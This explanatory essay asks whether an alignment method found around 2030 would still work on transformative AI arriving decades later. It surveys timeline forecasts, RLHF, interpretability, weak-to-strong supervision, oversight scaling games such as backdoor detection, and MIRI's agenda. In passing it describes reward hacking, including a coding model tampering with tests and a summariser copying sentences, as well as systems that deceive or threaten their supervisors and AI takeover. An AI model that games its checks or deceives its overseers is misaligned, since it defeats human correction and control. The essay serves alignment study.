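# How useful an alignment solution is to AI systems deployed decades after it is found

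## What does it mean for an alignment solution to come decades early?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system by rewarding some outputs and not others, rather than writing its goals into code, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted. A programming model that is rewarded whenever its code passes the tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Such failures are a nuisance in a weak system, but researchers worry mostly about stronger systems, which could do far more damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

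An alignment solution is a method, together with the understanding behind it, that would make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the intended goals. Partial results are called alignment work. The systems that most need a solution are transformative AI. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord uses this term for AI that changes civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He admits that the threshold is vague, but most plans need to have worked by the time AI reaches it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), he treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for alignment.

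Suppose researchers finish a solution designed for large language models in 2030. They have tested it on every such model in existence, and it works. Transformative AI arrives in 2055, and it is not a language model. Here 2030 is the solution date, 2055 is the arrival date (when someone first uses a transformative system), and the 25 years between them are the gap.

The gap matters because AI paradigms, the basic ways people build and train AI systems, change over time. The current paradigm is based on language models, which first learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks repeatedly and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Ord points out that nine years before his essay, there were no large language models, nor transformers, the network design they use. The gap in the example is almost three times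 as long as those nine years.

Relevance is the share of a solution's original value that it retains for the AI systems eventually deployed. If a method would have saved alignment researchers 10,000 working years in 2030 but would save them 2,000 in 2055, its relevance is 0.2. For a solution that either works or fails, relevance is the probability that it works, so 0.2 would mean a one-in-five chance that the 2030 method aligns the 2055 system. Relevance may fall at a steady yearly depreciation rate, or it may stay high for years and then drop sharply when the paradigm changes.

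### A recipe, a theory or a field

How fast it goes depends on what the researchers actually finished in 2030, and people use the word "solution" for rather different things.

The solution may be a finished training recipe that specifies which data to use, which behaviour to reward and in what order, and which checks to run before release. Engineers can apply a recipe at once, but each step assumes something about the system. For example, one check might be to read the model's chain of thought, the working notes that a language model writes in ordinary language before it answers. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord regards this legibility as an extraordinary safety advantage that earlier thinkers did not expect, and he warns against giving it up for a modest gain in efficiency. If a system deployed in 2055 does not reason in words, engineers cannot run this check. They could lose it even without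 a change of paradigm, if developers switched to illegible reasoning in 2032 while still using language models.

A general theory, by contrast, might explain how training gives rise to goals and state the conditions under which a system keeps the goals its developers intended. It need not mention text or transformers. If the 2055 system meets those conditions, engineers would know what to aim for, though they would still have to work out a new recipe, perhaps in a hurry. The theory could be correct and still not help them if the system doesn't meet the conditions.

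The third possibility is that 2030 leaves no finished solution, only partial results and a few thousand people who know how to use them. Strictly, this is alignment work rather than a solution, but it may be the most likely result of an early effort. A researcher who is 30 in 2030 will be 55 when the system arrives and may have left the field long before. But a field, unlike a recipe, can grow in the meantime. Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Alignment might not keep growing like this until 2055, though. Ord expects that if many years pass without the transformative effects that people concerned about AI catastrophe had talked about, their ideas may look discredited and they may lose much of their influence. Money and students would presumably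 go elsewhere.

### How likely is a gap of decades?

A gap of decades happens only if a solution is found soon and the AI systems it is meant for arrive late. If, hypothetically, someone sees a 10% chance of a solution by 2030, and a 20% chance that the systems would then arrive in 2055 or later, they should put the chance of both at 2%.

The many forecasts of AI's arrival refer to different events, which could be far apart in time. Ord thinks even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to become as competent as a senior professional. A forecast of raw capability and a forecast of economic upheaval could therefore differ by most of the gap in the example, even if both assume the same technical progress. The earlier event matters more for alignment, because a system might be able to take control well before it could run a law firm.

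Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, the same as he gave in July, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126.

The latest dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The survey counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is commercially available and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree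 before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; the superforecasters' median was 2047. An arrival in 2055 would therefore be unsurprising on the experts' forecast.

A first general AI system that arrived decades from now would be late by the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single unified system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, according to the criteria repeated in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy of the Metaculus forecast that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032.

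The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones on the way to transformative AI. One is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. In the group's August update, their colleague Brendan Halstead still gave a 20% chance that the automated coder would come after January 2035. That update also made explicit that all these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

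The group's forecasts then changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If they are right, the running example is unrealistic, because the system would arrive before the solution.

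Their largest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

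The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, thinks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks with clear-cut answers. He finds that tasks are much shorter in data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and that at OpenAI the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

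There are still two reasons not to take the late medians at face value. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in April and May and Ord spoke in July, months before METR published. Forecasters who expect a late arrival also have a worse recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. But *AI 2027*'s forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026), and a year of slower progress could make them later again. An arrival after 2050 looks less likely than it did in the spring, but the chance is not negligible.

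The reason powerful AI took so long to arrive would matter a great deal for whether an old alignment solution still works. Ord gives several technical reasons why progress might be slow. Growth in computing power may slacken, and the recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where training can check answers automatically, as it cannot for most other skills. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he suspects that the field may need new concepts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% said that current methods suffice. The sample is small, but if AI is delayed because language models were not enough, a long gap would tend to come with a change of paradigm, and a method from 2030 may be hard to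 reuse.

The other possibility is that governments or companies deliberately halt development, as Ord and the AI Futures Project both want, and resume it decades later with systems much like the ones they had shelved. Even a training recipe could still largely work after a 25-year gap of that sort.

### How far alignment is from solved in late 2026

It is optimistic to assume a solution by 2030. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic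 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is compatible with present models being fairly safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Low risk from systems that still work under human direction is, however, weak evidence about the risk from later systems that work without it.

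### Two separate questions

Suppose all the same that the 2030 method exists and that a new system is deployed in 2055. Whether the method works on that system does not settle whether researchers were right, given what they knew, to spend the late 2020s on it, or vice versa.

A method might work perfectly when transformative AI arrives and still have been a poor use of effort, perhaps because researchers in the 2040s, with more colleagues and better tools, would have found it in three years anyway, well before it was needed. Or it might be useless in 2055 but have been well worth producing, because in 2026 serious forecasters expected transformative AI within a couple of years, and a method for language models was the right preparation for that case. Ord tells Wiblin that feeling like a "chump" over an obsolete project does not show that the decision was wrong in expectation. To judge the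 decision, one needs to know the probability of each arrival date and have some idea of what other people would have discovered in the meantime, as well as whether the method stays relevant.

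## What kinds of alignment solution would still apply to very different systems?

Whether an alignment method found in 2030 works on a system deployed in 2055 depends on what the method assumes about the system, its supervisors and its work. Researchers may not notice an assumption until it stops being true. Suppose the method has three steps. Developers train a model on human text, train it further on the judgements of raters who compare pairs of its answers, and run a lie detector on its internal activity before release. All three steps work in 2030, but each could fail later for a different reason.

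### How a working method stops working

The most obvious cause is a change in how people build or train AI. To make the lie detector, engineers record the activity of the model's artificial neurons while it answers truthfully and while it lies on instruction. They fit a formula that separates the two sets of recordings. The formula has one weight for each neuron in one layer of one model, so it can't be used on another network. If the 2055 system is still a neural network, engineers could make new recordings and fit a new formula, perhaps within days. If it isn't, there may be nothing comparable to record. Kokotajlo's 2020 list of changes that might come before AGI includes brain emulation (a computer simulation of a scanned human brain) and neural tissue grown in a dish and trained to do useful work. Either could change which safety work is relevant.

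The work needed to adapt a method therefore matters a great deal. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Paul Christiano accepts that very few algorithms would work unmodified in a radically different setting. He would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to adapt. He worries about techniques that depend on insights nobody has yet, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all AI research. By this standard, a lie detector keeps nearly all its relevance if engineers can refit it in a week, but loses most of it if they must reinvent it.

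A system can also become too capable for people to judge its work, even if its design doesn't change. Christiano imagines a user who presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it does a task well. If the system becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell an excellent plan from one that merely looks excellent, and so rewards plans that look good. A capable enough system might also get more reward by deceiving or threatening the user than by planning parties. Tools for judging a system have the same weakness. Engineers tested the lie detector on lies they could recognise, and a system that misleads them in subtler ways may not set it off.

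An alignment solution may also not work in settings that nobody planned for. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this design in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Similarly, raters who judge single conversations in 2030 may learn little about how a system behaves when it runs a company for months alongside thousands of copies of itself.

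Finally, researchers may have defined the problem wrongly. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training a system on many scenes of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A system that learned this rule might fill the world with smiling animatronic dolls. A definition can also stop applying as the system learns. If developers specify a goal in terms of atoms, and the system later models the world with a deeper physics that has no atoms, they need a way to identify the goal in the new model.

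These causes depend on the length of the gap in different ways. If the solution addressed the wrong problem, it was already less relevant in 2030 than anyone thought, but a long gap gives researchers time to discover the mistake. New settings and more capable systems could make the recipe fail within two years. After a deliberate halt to development, the main threat to the recipe would be new uses people had found for the old models. After a change of paradigm, the lie detector would be the first part to stop working.

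### What three common methods assume

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method behind the recipe's second step. Raters compare answers, developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method can be used on almost any system that learns from reward, but it depends on raters who can tell better behaviour from worse. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, people who work on the method widely acknowledge that it probably won't scale to superhuman models, because raters may not be able to judge what those models do. The method could therefore still be usable decades after language models have been replaced, but fail on a language model in 2032 if that model is capable enough.

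Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If engineers can see how a model reached its answer, they rely less on being able to judge the answer itself. But the lie detector, like a map of which neurons represent what, describes a particular network. The general methods of interpretability should apply more widely. Switching off a component to see whether behaviour changes is worth trying on any system whose parts engineers can read and alter, though even that would be much harder with neural tissue in a dish.

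The third assumption, that a model has learned from human text before anyone tries to align it, is easy to overlook because every leading model now satisfies it. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill suggest that this might make the current paradigm unusually safe. Models gain a deep understanding of human values from the text, so training them afterwards to act on those values is relatively easy. They compare this with training AI from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, where it seems much harder to get the system to understand and adopt human goals.

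If they are right, the 2030 recipe may have solved an unusually easy version of the alignment problem. A few thousand examples of honest conduct might be enough for a model that has already learned the human concept of honesty. A system trained on StarCraft would have no such concept for the examples to pick out. Engineers in 2055 could therefore learn very little from the recipe about where to start, even if it is reliable on language models.

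One objection is that a system can understand human values without caring about them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway. Taylor and MacAskill can accept this, because they claim only that prior understanding makes the later training easier, and recent models give that claim some support. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that as models became more capable, they also became more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications, but it calls the improvement insufficient for the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also describes becoming less pessimistic over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work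 is done.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* agrees that language models contain no hidden, human-like schemer, but takes this as a sign that they lack something general intelligence requires. On that reading, good behaviour in today's models is little evidence of how generally intelligent systems would behave. The two readings are hard to tell apart in 2026, but the difference would become clear if transformative AI took until 2055 and then came from a different kind of system.

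Taylor and MacAskill expect the extra years of research, and a probably slower transition, to outweigh their point about the paradigm, so they don't conclude that a late arrival is more dangerous. They call their note rough and are not confident in its conclusions. But the paradigm point matters more for the usefulness of a method from 2030 than for overall risk, because the extra research of the 2040s would help people align the 2055 system without making the old method any more relevant.

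### Methods that scale

Christiano proposes working on scalable methods, which keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable, without needing a stream of new ideas. He adds that calling a method scalable is only meaningful with respect to a particular kind of progress, since AI can advance in different ways. He starts with progress that is easy to foresee, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer model classes.

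His test is whether a method would still work if that progress reached its limit, with a system so good at optimising that it always chooses the output that gets the most reward. The reward button fails, because that output may be a threat to the user. Copying people fails because it limits how well the system can perform. If developers train a self-driving car to do whatever an expert driver would do, it learns to wait a few hundred milliseconds before responding to brake lights, as human drivers do, even though the delay is pointless. However good the learning becomes, the car will never drive much better than a person, and developers who need something better will drop the method.

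The driving example shows that an alignment method can also lose relevance for economic reasons, because developers may not use a safe method that makes systems much worse. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a talk with the same title as the essay, sets a goal that accounts for this. For whatever AI actually works (the "benchmark"), researchers should be able to produce an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, and should still be able to do so as the ingredients improve. Otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. But the slides also note that this is a different problem for each possible AI. A scalable solution is meant to keep working as one kind of AI gets stronger, but there is much less reason to expect it to work if another kind replaces it.

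So it matters which kind of AI researchers plan for. Christiano focused on what he called prosaic AGI, which Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes as AGI that people build without fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. In 2016 Christiano put the chance of this above 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers did not yet need to know the details of such a system, because alignment proposals were still too vague for the details to matter. Even if AGI did require new ideas, he expected it to use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI and share some of its problems.

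He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know the design. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that work on one is useless for the others. An hour of work today on the likeliest design has a 50% chance of being useful. If researchers knew the design in advance, the same hour would certainly go to the right one, so the knowledge makes it at most twice as valuable. In general:

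gain from knowing the design ≤ 1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

A reader objected that a whole field would spread its effort over several designs, and would gain most from advance knowledge if the least likely design were the one built. Christiano replied that he was considering the first extra hour of work, which should go to the most likely design, and agreed that someone who got unlucky might achieve far less. His limit on the value of advance knowledge is reassuring if there are only a few serious candidates. But for 2055, the most likely design that anyone can specify today might have only a 10% chance of being built, in which case knowing the design could make an hour's work ten times as valuable.

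Ngo thinks the prosaic bet has proved correct, because AGI is much closer and nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. Christiano made his case in 2016, before the transformer existed, and it still applied after the architecture changed. A bet on the specific networks of 2016 would have held up less well than one on neural networks and more computing power. Still, ten years is less than half the gap in the running example, and Christiano himself called it plausible but unlikely that reinforcement learning, even broadly defined, would remain AI's dominant method.

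Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Soares and Fallenstein worked, doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI. They thought an aligned system would have to come from a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible approach. He added that if the MIRI researchers were right, the world needed to know, because it would have to coordinate to avoid building prosaic AGI. Ngo thinks both sides treated deep understanding as a tool for building AGI from scratch, and so neglected the possibility of using it to align neural networks that other people had built without it.

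### What happens when a system outgrows its supervisor

Much of this programme relies on people supervising systems that know more than they do. Researchers can't test that directly until such systems exist, so they put a weak AI model in the human's place. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes and all. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on correct answers, and calculated how much of the difference the weakly taught version made up:

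gap recovered = (weakly taught strong model − weak supervisor) / (well-taught strong model − weak supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model gets 75% right when trained on the supervisor's answers and 90% when trained on correct answers. Training on the supervisor's answers has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. If the model had copied the supervisor's answers, including the errors, it would have recovered none of the gap.

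The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5 when Burns and colleagues added a training term that favoured confidence in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. The strong models did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to ordinary alignment training, where they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

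The better results may also depend on the paradigm. GPT-4 could correct its teacher's mistakes because it had already learned much about the tasks from human text, and it needed the weak labels mainly to identify which knowledge to use. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this could make their results too optimistic, because a superhuman system may need abilities that people have never written about. They also warned that future models might be better at imitating their teachers' mistakes. A system that wasn't trained on human text might not correct its teacher at all.

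In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch or resist the other's deception, including the party game Mafia and a game in which the overseer must find a backdoor hidden in code. They measured general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, and worked out how skill at each game rises with it. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer. A chess player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91%.

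| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures already allow for a chain of models, in which each one that passes inspection helps to oversee the next. The rates fall further as the systems get stronger. The figures come from games between models that were told which side to play, so they don't give the odds of controlling a real system. But they do suggest that an oversight method works only up to some gap in ability between the system and its overseer, and that this limit varies a lot from task to task. If a method from 2030 came with a measurement of its limit, as it might, engineers in 2055 would at least know when to stop trusting it.

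The speed of progress also matters. Taylor and MacAskill note that the most viable ways to prevent a takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and expect these to work less well if capabilities rise rapidly. An old oversight method would therefore be more likely to work in 2055 if systems improved in small steps until then than if a new design suddenly surpassed every model people trusted.

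### Theory that does not depend on the architecture

Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold for almost any sufficiently advanced system, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They argued that testing could never be enough with stakes this high, because a very intelligent system may find strategies its designers never imagined. Developers would also need to understand why they should expect the system to behave well.

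In their view this understanding consists of a precise account of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until people have a working design, but researchers can start on the account of the problem immediately. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the position does not determine the next move, whereas each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which the machine explores the tree of all possible moves and works backwards from the endings. The full tree is far too large to build, but it gives programmers a definite solution for practical shortcuts to approximate.

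MIRI wanted a theory that applied to intelligence in general. Its questions included how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should handle mathematical facts it has no time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. None of these questions is about neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that the work might be irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations. Even if they succeeded completely, someone in 2055 would still have to show that the theory described the system actually in use.

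Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a mature theory of highly reliable agent design about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers align the first advanced AI systems, if they had done little other alignment research (*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, 2017). Allowing for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%. He could find no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or design a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. He thought that approximating such a theory might destroy the properties that made it attractive, and that its concepts might not suit the way real systems work.

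Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, because their theories helped engineers choose tools and judge their progress. He did not expect developers to prove their code safe. He worried about early design choices that seem small but are very hard to undo, such as how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. Programmers made that choice in the early 1970s, and it was still causing security holes more than 40 years later.

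Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. One commenter objected that this approach might look more promising only because fewer people had scrutinised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. For example, MIRI's idealised methods of prediction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

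Shannon's example partly supports both sides. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, still searched a tree of moves, so Shannon's idea had lasted more than 60 years and carried over to another game. But AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which branches to explore, and the theory of trees explains very little about what those networks had learned. In a language model, nearly all the interesting reasoning is learned in this way. Dewey expected the theory to fit such systems badly, and so far they have developed much as he thought they would.

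Dewey wrote that much of the chance he gave the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the systems of 2017. Most alignment work becomes less relevant as systems change over decades, but by his reasoning this theory could become more likely to apply. He also said he didn't know how to get much evidence about that possibility, so it is a poor basis for confidence.

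A less ambitious theory might last better. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* separates the hope of becoming less confused about intelligence from the hope of finding a precise mathematical theory of it. Clearer concepts could help researchers notice a badly posed problem in almost any system, even if researchers couldn't use them to prove anything about that system. Ngo now favours this kind of foundational work as a way to align neural networks. If it succeeded, it would be more useful in the next few years than MIRI's original programme, but it would presumably depend more on the architecture.

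### If the next paradigm is brain-like

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prepares for what he calls brain-like AGI, a very different paradigm from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will come from it. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He says that many of them agree, when he asks directly, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't.

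The system he has in mind would use reinforcement learning from the start. It would build its own model of the world, with one part choosing actions and another estimating how much reward would follow. Nobody has yet invented the version he expects. He writes in *My AGI safety research* that, as an alignment problem, the system has somewhat more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, such a system would pursue its goals ruthlessly and not care whether its own programmers lived or died. It would lack the advantage that Taylor and MacAskill describe, because it would not begin by learning to predict what people write.

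Older alignment work would then not always be less relevant. Work from 2016 on how game-playing agents exploit their rewards might apply better to Byrnes's system than a 2030 method for aligning language models. The 2030 method might still help indirectly, for instance if engineers used aligned language models to work out how to align the new system.

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned the forecast. One accused Byrnes of mixing uncontroversial points with claims that rested only on his intuition. Another thought AGI would probably be a language model with extra components rather than a new paradigm. In that case, the 2030 method would be more likely to still apply, since the text-trained part would still understand human values, but engineers would have to make sure the new components didn't override that part.

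The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes* (2026) had been surprised that Claude Code could become so capable while staying friendly. Byrnes still expects a qualitatively different kind of AI. Claude Code's friendliness is evidence against the view that language models this capable would already be dangerous, but it is weak evidence about a system that learns in another way. Byrnes's case for preparing does not depend on his forecast being right. He argues that researchers should plan for several algorithms because nobody knows which will produce AGI, and that far fewer people work on the brain-like one than on language models.

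His forecast deserves more weight in the running example than in predictions about 2028. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, it will almost certainly descend from current models, whereas a long delay would suggest that those models lacked something. Someone who wants a solution to last until 2055 should therefore take a change of paradigm seriously, even if they now think it unlikely.

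| Kind of solution | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People can tell good behaviour from bad | Systems whose work people can no longer judge |
| Interpretability tools | The internal structure they were developed on | A new architecture, or deception unlike any in the tests |
| Alignment training that builds on human text | The model already understands what people value | Systems that learn mainly from reward or from games |
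| Oversight by weaker models | The overseer is not too far behind, and the strong model has useful knowledge to draw out | A sudden jump in capability, or abilities absent from human text |
| Scalable methods for prosaic AGI | AI improves in foreseeable ways, without new ideas about intelligence | A paradigm that works on different principles |
| Theory independent of architecture | Someone can connect the ideal theory to a real system | Systems whose learned reasoning doesn't fit its concepts |
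| Work on brain-like AGI | Reinforcement learning with a learned world-model comes to dominate | Language models, perhaps with additions, turn out to be enough |

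## What became of earlier alignment research when language models arrived?

No alignment method has yet been used 25 years after it was found, but the field has already gone through one change of paradigm. In 2014 the most advanced AI systems recognised images or learned to play simple video games. By 2022 the systems that most needed aligning were language models. The fate of the earlier alignment work is the closest thing to a test of whether such work stays useful after a paradigm changes.

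To judge how well alignment research lasts, it is fairer to follow every item on lists that researchers drew up before language models arrived, because looking only at the best-known successes would lead to an overestimate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out six topics in the agenda that MIRI later renamed *Agent Foundations*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They chose problems that researchers could immediately study in experiments with the machine learning of the day, whereas the MIRI agenda assumed very little about how AI would work.

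| List | Topic | The question | Fate by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Side effects | How can the robot avoid breaking a vase that stands in its way? | Little sign of use |
| 2016 | Reward hacking | What stops it from earning its reward by closing its eyes to the mess? | In use after adaptation |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | How can it learn from people who have time to check only a little of its work? | In use after adaptation |
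| 2016 | Safe exploration | How can it try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in a socket? | Concept only |
| 2016 | Distributional shift | How will it cope in an office if it learned to clean in a factory? | Concept only |
| 2014 | Realistic world models | How should an agent learn about a world that it is part of? | Little sign of use |
| 2014 | Decision theory | What makes one available action the best? | Little sign of use |
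| 2014 | Logical uncertainty | How should an agent treat facts that it could work out but hasn't had time to? | Little sign of use |
| 2014 | Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | Little sign of use |
| 2014 | Corrigibility | What would make an agent let people correct it or shut it down? | Concept only |
| 2014 | Value learning | How can a system learn what people want from examples? | In use after adaptation |

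None of the eleven ideas is in use exactly as first proposed. The ratings are judgements, and the lowest rating is the least certain because showing that nobody uses an idea is much harder than showing that somebody does.

### From simulated backflips to chatbots

Learning a reward from human feedback is the clearest case of earlier alignment research carrying over to language models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested addressing scarce oversight by training a second model to predict the reward, so that people would need to judge only a small share of the system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work with modern neural networks. Other researchers had already trained much simpler agents on human ratings and rankings.

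In their experiments, an agent plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The second network, called the reward model, gives each clip a score. The two scores determine how likely the person is to prefer clip A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, while the agent learns to do whatever scores highly. People continue to judge new clips as the agent improves, so that it can't keep exploiting mistakes in an outdated reward model.

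The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per task. From this feedback, agents learned most of the games and robot tasks without access to the true score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, and it is unclear how anyone could have written a reward for that by hand.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. People now chose the best of four pieces of text. The reward model had to understand language, so the researchers built it from GPT-2 itself. They also had to stop the model from drifting into incoherent text that happened to score well, and did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

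adjusted reward = predicted reward − β × log(new probability of the text / original probability of the text)

The penalty is about 2.3β for a text that has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, where β sets the penalty's strength. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

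The method worked less well for summarising. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. So reward hacking still occurred when researchers applied the method to language models.

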